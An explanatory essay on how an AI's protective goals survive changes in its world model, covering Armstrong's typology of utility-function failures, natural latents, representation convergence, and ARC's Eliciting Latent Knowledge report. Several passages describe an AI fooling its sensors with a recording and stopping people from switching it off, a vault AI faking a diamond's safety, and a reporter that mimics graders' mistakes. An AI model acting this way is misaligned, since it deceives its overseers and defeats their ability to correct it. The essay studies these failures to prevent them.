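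Pärnpuu argues that changes of theory differ so much in difficulty that they call for different methods. The easiest have bridge laws, which connect a term in one theory to a term in another, such as heat to the motion of molecules. Translation is harder when many different physical arrangements realise one old category, as they do for pain in people and chimpanzees. Even carbon, which seems to have a simple bridge law, includes atoms with different numbers of neutrons. He considers incommensurable theories the hardest, since neither new observations nor logical analysis is enough to connect them.

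The agent could sensibly ask its programmers what to do about carbon-14, but it would have to know who they are. If its definition of a programmer also involves carbon atoms, the change of theory that confused it about diamonds could leave it unable to identify them. The problem can also arise without new physics, because an agent changes its model when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds internally. According to Arbital's article, this will probably happen much earlier.

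Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that someone who valued X and learns that X consists of Y should, by default, value Y as they valued X, unless they have some reason not to. Someone who wanted the world to be warm, and then learned that warmth is the disordered motion of particles, could despair because there is "really" no warmth. Or they could conclude that the particles' motion is warmth, and that bathwater is as warm as ever. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent, so the article appeals to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing. This default seems good for a protective goal, because people remain worth protecting whatever they turn out to be made of. It is harder to apply if X turns out to be several things, as when someone who valued "heat" learns that a chilli and a fireplace are hot in quite different ways.

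### Valuing things that may not exist

The default doesn't work for souls, because on the new theory they aren't made of anything. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the difficulty goes well beyond such exotic cases, because what people value depends mainly on latent variables in their models of the world. These are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Someone who wants their friends to be happy wants the happiness itself, which they can only infer, and not just to see smiles or believe that their friends are happy. They can also want happiness for people they will never meet. But if they want ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that wish.

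An AI system that tries to serve people may therefore make wrong predictions if it uses their model of the world. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables that people's values depend on. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to find what, if anything, those variables correspond to. He thinks it is solvable for some of them. "Tree", for instance, refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

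The problem is harder than de Blanc's in one respect. De Blanc's programmers wrote the old model themselves, so they could put its matrices into a formula, but here the old model is in people's heads and the system sees mostly their behavior. If the system asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, they will usually miss any mass graves, and it might learn that they prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. The reporter network that learns what its graders believe has the same fault.

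People whose values refer to something unreal don't all react alike when they find out. Consider someone who justifies nearly every moral rule, from honesty to not killing relatives, by the need to keep the spirits of their ancestors happy. On learning that there are no spirits, they might:

- give up every value that they had justified in this way and keep the rest
- keep all the same values without the spirits
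- keep them all, but understand "making the ancestors happy" more abstractly
- keep most of them, and change those that the belief in spirits had distorted.

These responses lead to different utility functions. A translation that treated the spirits' happiness as a constant would amount to the first response, and so could discard the rule against killing relatives along with the rule about offerings.

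Most people who believe in ancestor spirits also love their families, and would probably go on protecting them if they stopped believing in the spirits, because people's values have many separate sources. The example may therefore seem contrived, but it still applies to a written objective, which may have only one source. One proposal is that an AI system should learn how people revise their own concepts, and follow the revisions they would endorse on reflection. This looks more promising than a purely structural map because it uses information about values. But the ancestor worshipper may not yet know which of the four responses they would endorse.

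### How much damage a bad translation does

In 2011 the researcher Stuart Armstrong graded what could happen to an AI's utility function if the AI failed to resolve an ontological crisis. Pärnpuu reproduces his typology. The version below adds an invented example to each grade, about an AI whose goal is to prevent deaths.

| What happens | Example | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
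| The AI can't make sense of the world | It can't plan anything | Very unlikely | None |
| The utility function is scrambled and the AI can't influence it | "Deaths" now depends on the exact positions of air molecules | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| The utility function is scrambled and the AI can influence it | "Deaths" now refers to triangular objects | People may notice the change | Very high |
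| The utility function gains a lot of noise | The AI prevents deaths, but counts permanently sedated people as saved | Hard to notice | Maximal |
| The utility function gains a little noise | The AI misjudges a few borderline cases | Some precautions may still work | High |

Armstrong thinks complete incomprehension is unlikely because the AI's own observations and reasoning would normally have led it to the new theory. He considers a noisy version of the right goal more dangerous than a wholly alien one, because people might recognise the alien goal in time. An AI with the noisy goal would behave well in most situations where anyone checked.

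Armstrong's low rating for a goal that the AI can't influence is more doubtful. He expects such an AI to become inactive, but it might act on the remote chance that some action does affect its goal, and could gather resources to find out. Subsystems with their own goals, such as a memory-management program, might also keep operating after the main goal stopped giving direction. All of these ratings are guesses, since Armstrong had no AI in such a crisis to study. The point about noise is still a good reason not to judge a translation by whether the agent's behaviour looks normal.

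### Keeping the old model for values

People have coped with several revolutions in physics without doing anything like what de Blanc describes. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2012) compares them to a robot that collects loose change around a house. The robot's model contains everyday objects such as coins, people and pets, and its utility function takes a list of these objects, with their shapes and colours, as input. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the utility function receives particles instead, and the robot crashes.

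Wei Dai thinks that humans avoid this by never making the upgrade. Their everyday model contains the self, other people and inanimate matter, and their values continue to refer to these. They use the formulas of physics in limited circumstances to improve their predictions, without changing the rest of the model. For example, an engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a medical scanner without deciding which patterns of particles constitute pain. Wei Dai doesn't count loss of faith in God as a severe crisis, because the new model still contains people and matter and differs mainly in having no gods.

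An AI system built on the same plan could use any model for prediction but assign value only to states described in everyday terms. This avoids the mistake of imposing the old ontology on the system's predictions as well as its goal, as the programmers did with the agent that believed only in indivisible atoms.

It doesn't remove the need for a translation, however. If the system predicts in terms of particles what a plan would do to a town, something has to turn that prediction into a statement about how many people will be alive, which is the role of de Blanc's φ. In humans, perception and habit make this translation very well for familiar scenes, since anyone can recognise a living person without a theory of what life is. Programmers could require every new hypothesis in the system to come with such a map to everyday states, but then a true theory with no natural map would have to be left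 out or given an artificial one.

Wei Dai also raises the possibility that no satisfactory translation exists. Evolution assembled our everyday models from rules of thumb, so any way of translating our values into physics might look arbitrary. One commenter replied that the problem instead has too many solutions. Many utility functions over particles would have the robot collect coins in its familiar house, and they differ only in what they would have it do elsewhere. The corridor example supports the commenter, because the problem there was that "cell 3" had two good translations.

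Keeping the old model for values stops working when the things people value no longer fit that model. Wei Dai's examples are people with unfamiliar kinds of mind, people with enormous numbers of copies running on strange hardware, and people who have merged into group minds without clear boundaries. An agent that thought in everyday terms could recognise that a plague had wiped out a city. But if everyone in the city had merged into a single mind, the agent would have no basis for choosing between reporting that one person was left and reporting that everyone had survived, because in the everyday model each person has one body and one mind.

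## Which concepts are sure to reappear in a successor theory?

One could write a protective goal in terms that any accurate successor theory is bound to contain, so that the goal doesn't need repair after each change of theory. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, and David Lorell prove that a concept with certain statistical properties must reappear, in a precise sense, in a large class of rival models. Unlike Lewis's natural properties, these statistical properties can be checked without knowing the successor theory.

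### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Alice could be a scientist today and Bob a scientist after the next scientific revolution, or they could be a person and an AI system. They make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to know, before she has seen Bob's model, whether her latent variable will be a function of his. If so, anyone who knows the value of Bob's could in principle work out the value of hers.

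A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once you know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

If you roll a loaded die twice without knowing how it is loaded, a six on the first roll makes a six on the second more likely. Once you know the loading, the first roll no longer helps you predict the second, so the loading accounts for all of the correlation between them.

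A latent is redundant if you can work it out from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows it.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties natural, and one of their main examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Temperature is redundant because any chunk with enough molecules gives almost the same reading as any other. It also mediates because molecular motion is chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about a distant one. Temperature has already survived one change of theory, as physicists kept it when they stopped believing that heat was a fluid called caloric.

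Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always takes the same value in both observations and the two are otherwise independent.

### Why the guarantee holds

Bob's latent should mediate between X₁ and X₂ if his theory explains what they have in common. If it does, and Alice's latent is redundant, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. In the exact case, this follows because fixing the value of Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both of these are Alice's latent, so they are always equal, and independent quantities can only be always equal if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with a single value of Alice's, so an exact translation map must exist. De Blanc's program, by contrast, had to search for a map and could end up with a poor one.

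No condition weaker than redundancy would be enough. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This counts as mediation because once you know X₁, nothing left in it could help you predict X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can compute it from X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so she must be able to compute it from X₂ too, which is what redundancy means. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, such as the number seven, which is a function of anything but carries no information about the world.

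Real latents are only approximately redundant. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation by ε_med bits, and each part of the world leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about hers.

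They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority as the first. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of 0.06, and the doubt is then about one bit, which suggests an average of 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias, or any other latent that makes the batches independent, determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. (Keeping track of the errors separately halves this for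 the bias.)

The example would have failed if each part had been a single flip, because one flip gives little evidence about the bias.

### Candidate terms for a protective goal

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss existential catastrophe, so this example only illustrates how their test might be applied. Let X₁ be the state of Europe in the year 2300, and X₂ the state of South America. "Humans are extinct" is nearly redundant over X₁ and X₂. If people survive, they will probably live on both continents, and either one will have lit cities, ploughed fields and radio traffic. If they are extinct, both continents will be empty. The statement doesn't mediate, because two inhabited continents have much more in common than being inhabited, but the proof only requires Alice's latent to be redundant. So any successor theory that explains what the continents have in common will determine, at least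 approximately, whether humans are extinct.

"This person is dead" is also a good candidate to reappear, since we can check it by any of several signs: pulse, breathing, brain activity and, some hours later, body temperature. These signs conflict when a ventilator keeps a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working, and people have disagreed about whether such a patient is dead.

"The future is worth having" almost certainly fails. A prosperous Europe is weak evidence about whether South America is a prison, and weaker evidence about settlements on other planets a thousand years later. Even complete knowledge of both continents might not settle whether the future is worth having, because two people can agree on all the facts and value them differently. "The loss is permanent" fails because it concerns what happens later, which can't be reliably inferred from any part of the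 present world. A reader in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* makes the general point that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. A successor theory might still contain such concepts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Some quantities, such as the number of people alive, don't need the theorem. That number can't be determined from one continent alone, but if Alice and Bob can both count the people on each continent, they can add up the counts without using a latent.

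The test identifies concepts that will last, but these may not be the ones that matter. The medieval benefactor could have noticed that no observation revealed whether a soul was saved, and taken this as a warning that the concept might not last. "Baptised" would have passed, because people could learn it from either the parish register or the neighbours' memories, but he valued baptism only as a means. The test also doesn't settle the case of uploads. "No human bodies remain" and "no human minds remain" could both be redundant, in which case a successor theory would determine both, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either as the meaning of "extinct".

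### Where the guarantee weakens

The error in bits is an average, so it can be small even if the errors in rare cases are large. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 98% chance that people live on both continents in 2300, a 1% chance that humans are extinct, and a 1% chance that the only survivors are in New Zealand. If she sees people in Europe, she knows that humans are not extinct. There is a 2% chance that Europe is empty, in which case extinction and survival are equally likely. Her average uncertainty is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits, about a third of the figure for the coins. Yet whenever extinction is a serious possibility, she can only guess whether it has happened. Bob's theory could therefore satisfy the conditions without having a latent that distinguishes extinction from a surviving colony. Adding New Zealand as a third part wouldn't help, because each part has to reveal the answer by itself.

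The measure also makes theories look better than they are when the event is improbable. Before Alice looks at anything, her uncertainty about extinction is only 0.08 bits. A theory with no information about extinction would therefore pass if she tolerated an error of 0.12 bits, the bound in the coin example. Anyone who used this theorem for a protective goal would need a small error within the dangerous cases.

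Alice and Bob also have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but scientific revolutions often change predictions. They only need to agree about the chosen observations, so one can pick some that both theories predict correctly, as Newton's and Einstein's theories both do for falling apples. But they also have to agree on the probabilities. If a new theory of the climate raised the chances of extinction and of the New Zealand colony to 20% each, Alice and Bob would still agree about what an empty continent looks like, but Bob would calculate an average uncertainty of 0.4 bits instead of 0.02.

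Wentworth and Lorell had already raised this weakness in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, where they ask what happens if two agents' predictions are only approximately the same. In the discussion of their later paper, they confirm that the theorems don't always hold when predictions differ in this way. A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of weighing all computable hypotheses, does hold. This weakness is serious for work on existential risk, because the disagreement that matters most may be a slight one about an improbable scenario.

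Even where the guarantee holds, it only establishes that a function exists. If Bob's latent is the complete physical state of Europe, whether Europe contains people is a function of that latent, but somebody still has to write a program that recognises people in the physical description. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must do the hard work of matching words to latents. Engineers who want a reporter network to answer questions about deaths face a similar task.

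A coin's bias is a noisy latent. Even a thousand flips don't fix it exactly, so it isn't strictly redundant. A looser condition requires only that, once you have seen one batch of flips, the other adds almost nothing to what you know about the bias. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever a latent meets this looser condition, a strictly defined one exists with at most nine times the total error. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in the proof. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) presents a new proof that Lorell produced with help from AI models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

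The new proof multiplied the error by up to 1,771, and others have since reduced this factor to 96. If a noisy latent has an error of 0.001 bits, the factor of 96 guarantees a strict one with an error below 0.1 bits. The original factor would give a bound of about 1.8 bits, more than the total uncertainty of any yes-or-no question. Lorell's numerical tests suggest the true factor is around 2.

### Other accounts of shared concepts

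A realistic theory has many latents, some general and some specific, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is about how to organise them. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor can ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explained differential equations, the clerk would fetch the same explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects. It is better to put the explanation in a third notebook with both tags.

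The notebooks stand for latents. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal ways of organising them roughly correspond to each other. Gillen and Chiang show in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

However, the correspondence can be loose. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers two people who summarise a random walk by recording its position at different moments. Each can roughly reconstruct any entry in the other's record, but only by combining several of their own. "Extinction" might likewise correspond to a combination of several concepts in a new theory, and whoever held the goal would have to keep that combination intact. Demski adds that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and that the theory of condensation ignores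 how much computation is needed. Eisenstat's main example involves dice, and he would like less artificial ones.

Concepts also change while people are using them. Astronomers merged the morning star and the evening star into Venus, and later removed Pluto from the planets. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) defines concepts as parts of a description of experience, any one of which can be recovered from the rest. Each new piece of experience goes to the concept that gives the shortest description of it. A small "seed", such as a few examples, can be enough for another agent to rebuild a concept within its own experience. This might be a way to pass "human" on to a successor system using little information. But the boundary of the concept would then depend on what makes descriptions short. If the shortest description grouped people with their uploaded copies, the copies would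 count as human, whether or not anyone thought they should.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a translation of a concept is sound if the same objects fall under the concept before and after. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) isn't. The paper points out that nobody can test a model's agreement with human reasoning on every possible input, because the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no feature. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels gives 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. The test becomes manageable if a small set of soundly translated concepts contains all the information relevant to the task. A test on familiar objects would still leave out uploads and group minds.

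### Do trained models arrive at the same concepts?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the internal representations of AI models converge on a common statistical picture of the world as the models become more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes how they measured whether different models, including image and text models, place the same items close together. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that convergence is common in practice.

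Later studies have made the evidence less clear. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which compares a score with scores from shuffled data, and most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Items still tended to have the same near neighbours across networks, but the distances between them differed.

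Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the highest score across a network's layers. They regard global convergence as an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and suggests that some of the measured agreement may come from chance correlations.

Ziyin and Chuang prove convergence for deep linear networks, a simple kind of network. Two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by the standard method, learn the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. Most of the solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property, so the agreement comes from the training method and not just from the task. The proof also suggests at least six ways convergence can fail.

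Agreement about neighbours would be only modest reassurance for a protective goal. Two networks can both place pictures of hospitals near pictures of ambulances, even if neither represents whether the patient survived. The networks may also share human concepts because much of their training data is human writing and photographs. A system that developed a new physics from raw measurements would get less help from such data. An agent would plan using models that predict the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have done little work on convergence in these models.

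Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well also learns the concepts behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces to see whether it would use Newton's law to predict others, and its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formulas that best matched these predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass and distance doesn't appear. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

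The board game Othello gave a similar result. The networks nearly always proposed legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves. It had retained enough information about the board to propose legal moves, its original task. A goal about the colours of particular pieces would therefore have had nothing reliable to refer to.

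Vafa and colleagues' result is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. A network that predicts a planet's later positions must encode information about its orbit, and the planet's acceleration at each point is a function of that information. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on such a function when it learns something new. A successor model can therefore determine a concept, in the theorem's sense, without using it to generalise.

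Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated symbol for each, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and checked how well a simple linear formula could read two sets of quantities from its internal states:

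| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Gravitational force (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network fitted ellipses to orbits, as Kepler did, when it had a long memory, but computed forces, as Newton did, when its memory was short. The Keplerian version made better long-range predictions, so choosing the most accurate model would not have led to Newton's concepts.

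The two networks learned from the same kind of data, and the engineers' choice of memory length determined which ontology each one used. Each network still contained an imperfect version of the other's concepts. An R² of 0.9 means that the linear formula leaves about a tenth of the variation unexplained. If engineers used a shorter memory to retrain an agent with a goal about the shapes of orbits, the goal could lose that much precision, though a more complicated formula might recover some of it.

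## Can catastrophe be defined by ordinary facts about human lives?

If the length of a network's memory can determine whether it represents orbits by ellipses or by forces, it may be unwise to write a protective goal in the deep concepts of any theory. The goal could instead refer to things that don't seem to depend on a theory, such as the signals that reach an agent's sensors, what people feel, or ordinary human facts. Ordinary human facts are those that people can state and check without a fundamental theory, such as whether someone is alive, fed or free.

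### Goals about sensory input

A goal about sensory input needs no translation when physics changes. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has such a goal. At each step it receives an observation and a number called the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs that could be generating these inputs. In simplified form, the value of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) is

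V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

The sum covers every program q that fits the inputs so far. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward it would send if the agent followed π. A program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. No computer could do the whole calculation, but theorists compare real agents with AIXI as an ideal.

AIXI's formula uses only the lengths and outputs of programs, one of which might simulate atoms and another quantum fields. AIXI's goal therefore stays the same when evidence shifts weight from the first program to the second. It doesn't need a translation map, as de Blanc's agent did, and it doesn't risk becoming indifferent to the only universe it is likely to live in, as the diamond-making agent did.

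The drawback is that the agent's goal is the signal itself, whatever the engineers wanted it to indicate. Suppose they connect a camera and send a reward of 1 for every day it shows people alive and well. Guarding the people would earn the reward 95% of the time, and showing the camera a recording of them would earn it 99% of the time. An agent with this goal would play the recording and would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Extra sensors would make this harder, but an agent that plans better than the engineers might still manage it.

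### Goals about felt experience

What people feel also seems not to depend on which physical theory is true, since a toothache hurts whether teeth consist of atoms or fields. An existential catastrophe could then be defined as a large and lasting loss of the good experiences that people would otherwise have had.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to valuing only experience. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick expects people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. An AI system that protected only experiences could put all of humanity into such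 tanks without causing any loss by its own definition.

Some of the reluctance may just be attachment to the life one already has. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and many said they would stay. But the objection holds even if some people would choose to plug in. When people disagree about whether life in a tank is a good life, a protective goal shouldn't let an AI system settle that question for everyone.

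The system would also have to find out what people feel from their words, faces or brain scans, all of which it could tamper with. Illusionists deny that experience, as we usually conceive of it, exists, so the concept of experience may depend on theory more than it seems to when we have a toothache.

### The diamond in the vault

A definition based on ordinary facts about human lives avoids Nozick's objection, because somebody floating in a tank isn't writing a novel, even if they feel as though they are. But it is hard to get an AI system to report such facts when people can't check them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains this problem with a story about a vault.

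An AI system protects a diamond from thieves by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the video would look perfect.

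This is the same problem as with AIXI's goal, but here it may be solvable. If the predictor can predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a robbery, its internal states must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to be able to ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

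To get answers, engineers train a reporter network of the kind described earlier. This training could produce either of two reporters, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator converts the predictor's states into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

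The translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a trick fools the people who grade them, so the grades can't favour the translator. If the graders make a mistake, the human simulator even scores better, because it copies the mistake.

The report looks for a training method that always produces the translator. It proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" imagines a case where it fails. In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits one that the observers don't think of. The operator knows what really happened, so a reporter that copied the observers would now give wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter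 passes the training but still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

The builder can then have AI assistants teach people the missing physics. But networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that reduce their errors, and this may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science, so people could fall behind the predictor no matter how good their assistants were.

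Penalising slow reporters looks more promising, since the translator can reuse computation that the predictor has already done. The breaker responds with a case in which a robber rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, even if the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft takes place. A reporter that stopped once it had established either that the diamond was safe or that people would think so would finish sooner than an honest one.

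Each of the report's methods fails in at least one case its authors could imagine. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in the worst case.

### Asking only clear questions

Christiano and colleagues limit the task to what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter only has to answer questions that already make sense to people and that would have a clear answer for anyone who understood what was happening. This includes whether a plan will kill the people in a town, but not whether an uploaded copy of someone will be the same person.

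The report suggests that this could be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can work out what they want later, and the report sketches a chain of delegates for doing so. No one needs subtle concepts to see that people are safe in a future that is going well. Once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, the report argues, "something has already gone wrong". The system could therefore give wrong answers about unclear cases without doing harm, provided it avoids those situations.

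The narrow approach makes catastrophe much easier to define. Lewis's method requires deciding whether "death" covers a man whose brain a scanner has destroyed and copied. On the narrow approach, a plan to scan everyone is unacceptable simply because people can't say whether anyone would survive it.

The argument needs some qualification, because hospitals already have patients who are neither clearly alive nor clearly dead, and their existence doesn't mean that civilisation has gone wrong. The argument is more plausible if it covers only unclear cases that occur on a large scale or that an AI system's own plan would create. It also assumes that the system has at least one plan with a clearly good outcome. If every plan had an unclear outcome, a rule against unclear outcomes would give no guidance.

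### How people came to look safe

People can look safe on a screen when they aren't, so the narrow approach also needs a way to tell real safety from an imitation. Christiano and colleagues propose asking why the people look safe. In the normal explanation, they had what they needed, stayed alive, and appeared on a working camera. In other explanations, the camera is pointed at a moving picture, automata, or actors who have learned to look happy, or it shows the original people but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

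In all these other stories, somebody had to work hard to make the result look normal, because a screen could have shown almost anything. The reporter needn't describe the trick, because even if the reporter answered that the image arose "by chance", people would know that the normal story was false.

The report applies this test to a strawberry. Suppose someone asks an AI system to make one from scratch. No rule states exactly which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so it may be unclear whether the system has succeeded. It is much clearer whether an object came from a strawberry plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant. Tracing this history back far enough leads to a plant that existed before the AI system did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant. People could be identified in the same way, as those who were born to human parents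 and have been living ever since, without defining "human" in terms of atoms or fields.

The chair example deals with an ontology that lacks lasting objects. Someone asks an AI system that describes the world as constantly changing fields whether this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. It should say yes, because the chair staying put explains why the view at 7:06 matches the view at 7:05. If somebody had secretly swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05, the explanation that it looks the same because nothing happened to it would be false. That explanation would also be false if they had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, even though philosophers might disagree about whether it was still the same chair. The test can therefore avoid questions of identity by using the cause of the resemblance instead.

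Miasma is a harder case because the people asking about it have a false theory. Suppose ten guests fall ill with flu after a party and blame bad air, while the AI system's model contains viruses. Christiano and colleagues don't think a method should fail for mishandling such a murky case, but they would like the system to report that miasma was present. Their reason is that something real caused the pattern that the guests use the word to explain. If someone had instead poisoned the guests, the system should report that there was no miasma, since the resemblance to miasma would be a coincidence.

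This is close to Lewis's idea that a term names whatever comes nearest to filling its role. It has a similar weakness, because the best answer available in the old vocabulary can still lead people to do the wrong thing. For example, a host who hears that miasma was present at a party may burn incense before the next one and invite the guests who are still coughing.

The test can also miss causes that people regard as mere chance. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because of tiny machines in his brain. In the report, "randomness" counts as an answer because Alice never expected any further explanation. By contrast, if she asks him for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", it would be plainly false that he said it because he learned it at school.

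That leaves room for manipulation. A system that could predict the effects of advertisements might show someone a ten-second advertisement that leads them to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. All the ordinary facts about the person would look normal. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with what the person would have concluded after watching other advertisements that had seemed just as harmless. If hardly any of these led them to paperclips, the conclusion is suspect. But they point out that the comparison could also make sane people's conclusions look suspect. If most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, the people who breathed normal air would be the exception. The system would need a preference for the conditions that people are adapted to, which is a judgement about which human lives are going well.

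### A model that contains no people

Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which the predictor, unlike in the cases so far, might contain nothing that corresponds to diamonds or people. The builder proposes searching for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve its predictions, then having people use the improved model to label difficult cases. The breaker replies that the best model may contain none of the familiar concepts. For example, it might predict a society's future from laws about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. People could then use the model to predict the video, but not to tell whether the diamond was in the vault.

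Christiano and colleagues consider a neat replacement, such as atoms giving way to strings, less likely than a messy one, in which people wouldn't even recognise the model's parts as concepts. They suggest that people might still be able to work out the correspondence by studying the model. If aliens were simulating our universe and gave us their code, we might need only a few years to find ourselves in it, even if it would have taken us tens of thousands of years to write. The right answer might be obvious once someone found it. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure that would identify the right correspondence for any model, and they don't have one. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests that a fact as redundant as human extinction could be recovered from an accurate model, but it doesn't show how to recover it.

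A later reply to the report argues that a fully automatic method would have implausibly strong consequences. Suppose the method never labels the diamond safe when it isn't, and that it always correctly identifies at least one safe case beyond whatever set people can label. Engineers could add that case to the labelled set and run the method again. It would then have to identify another safe case, and so on. If the process never stalled, it would eventually classify every case correctly, including some so strange that people would have to revise their concepts before they could classify them. The right revision depends on what people want the concepts for, which again raises the question of where the method would get information about their values.

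Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A diamond changed in the same way would be as good as the original. If the people who supplied the training data had never heard of mirror-image molecules, the method would have to discover by itself that the change affects whether the dog is healthy but not whether the diamond is in the vault.

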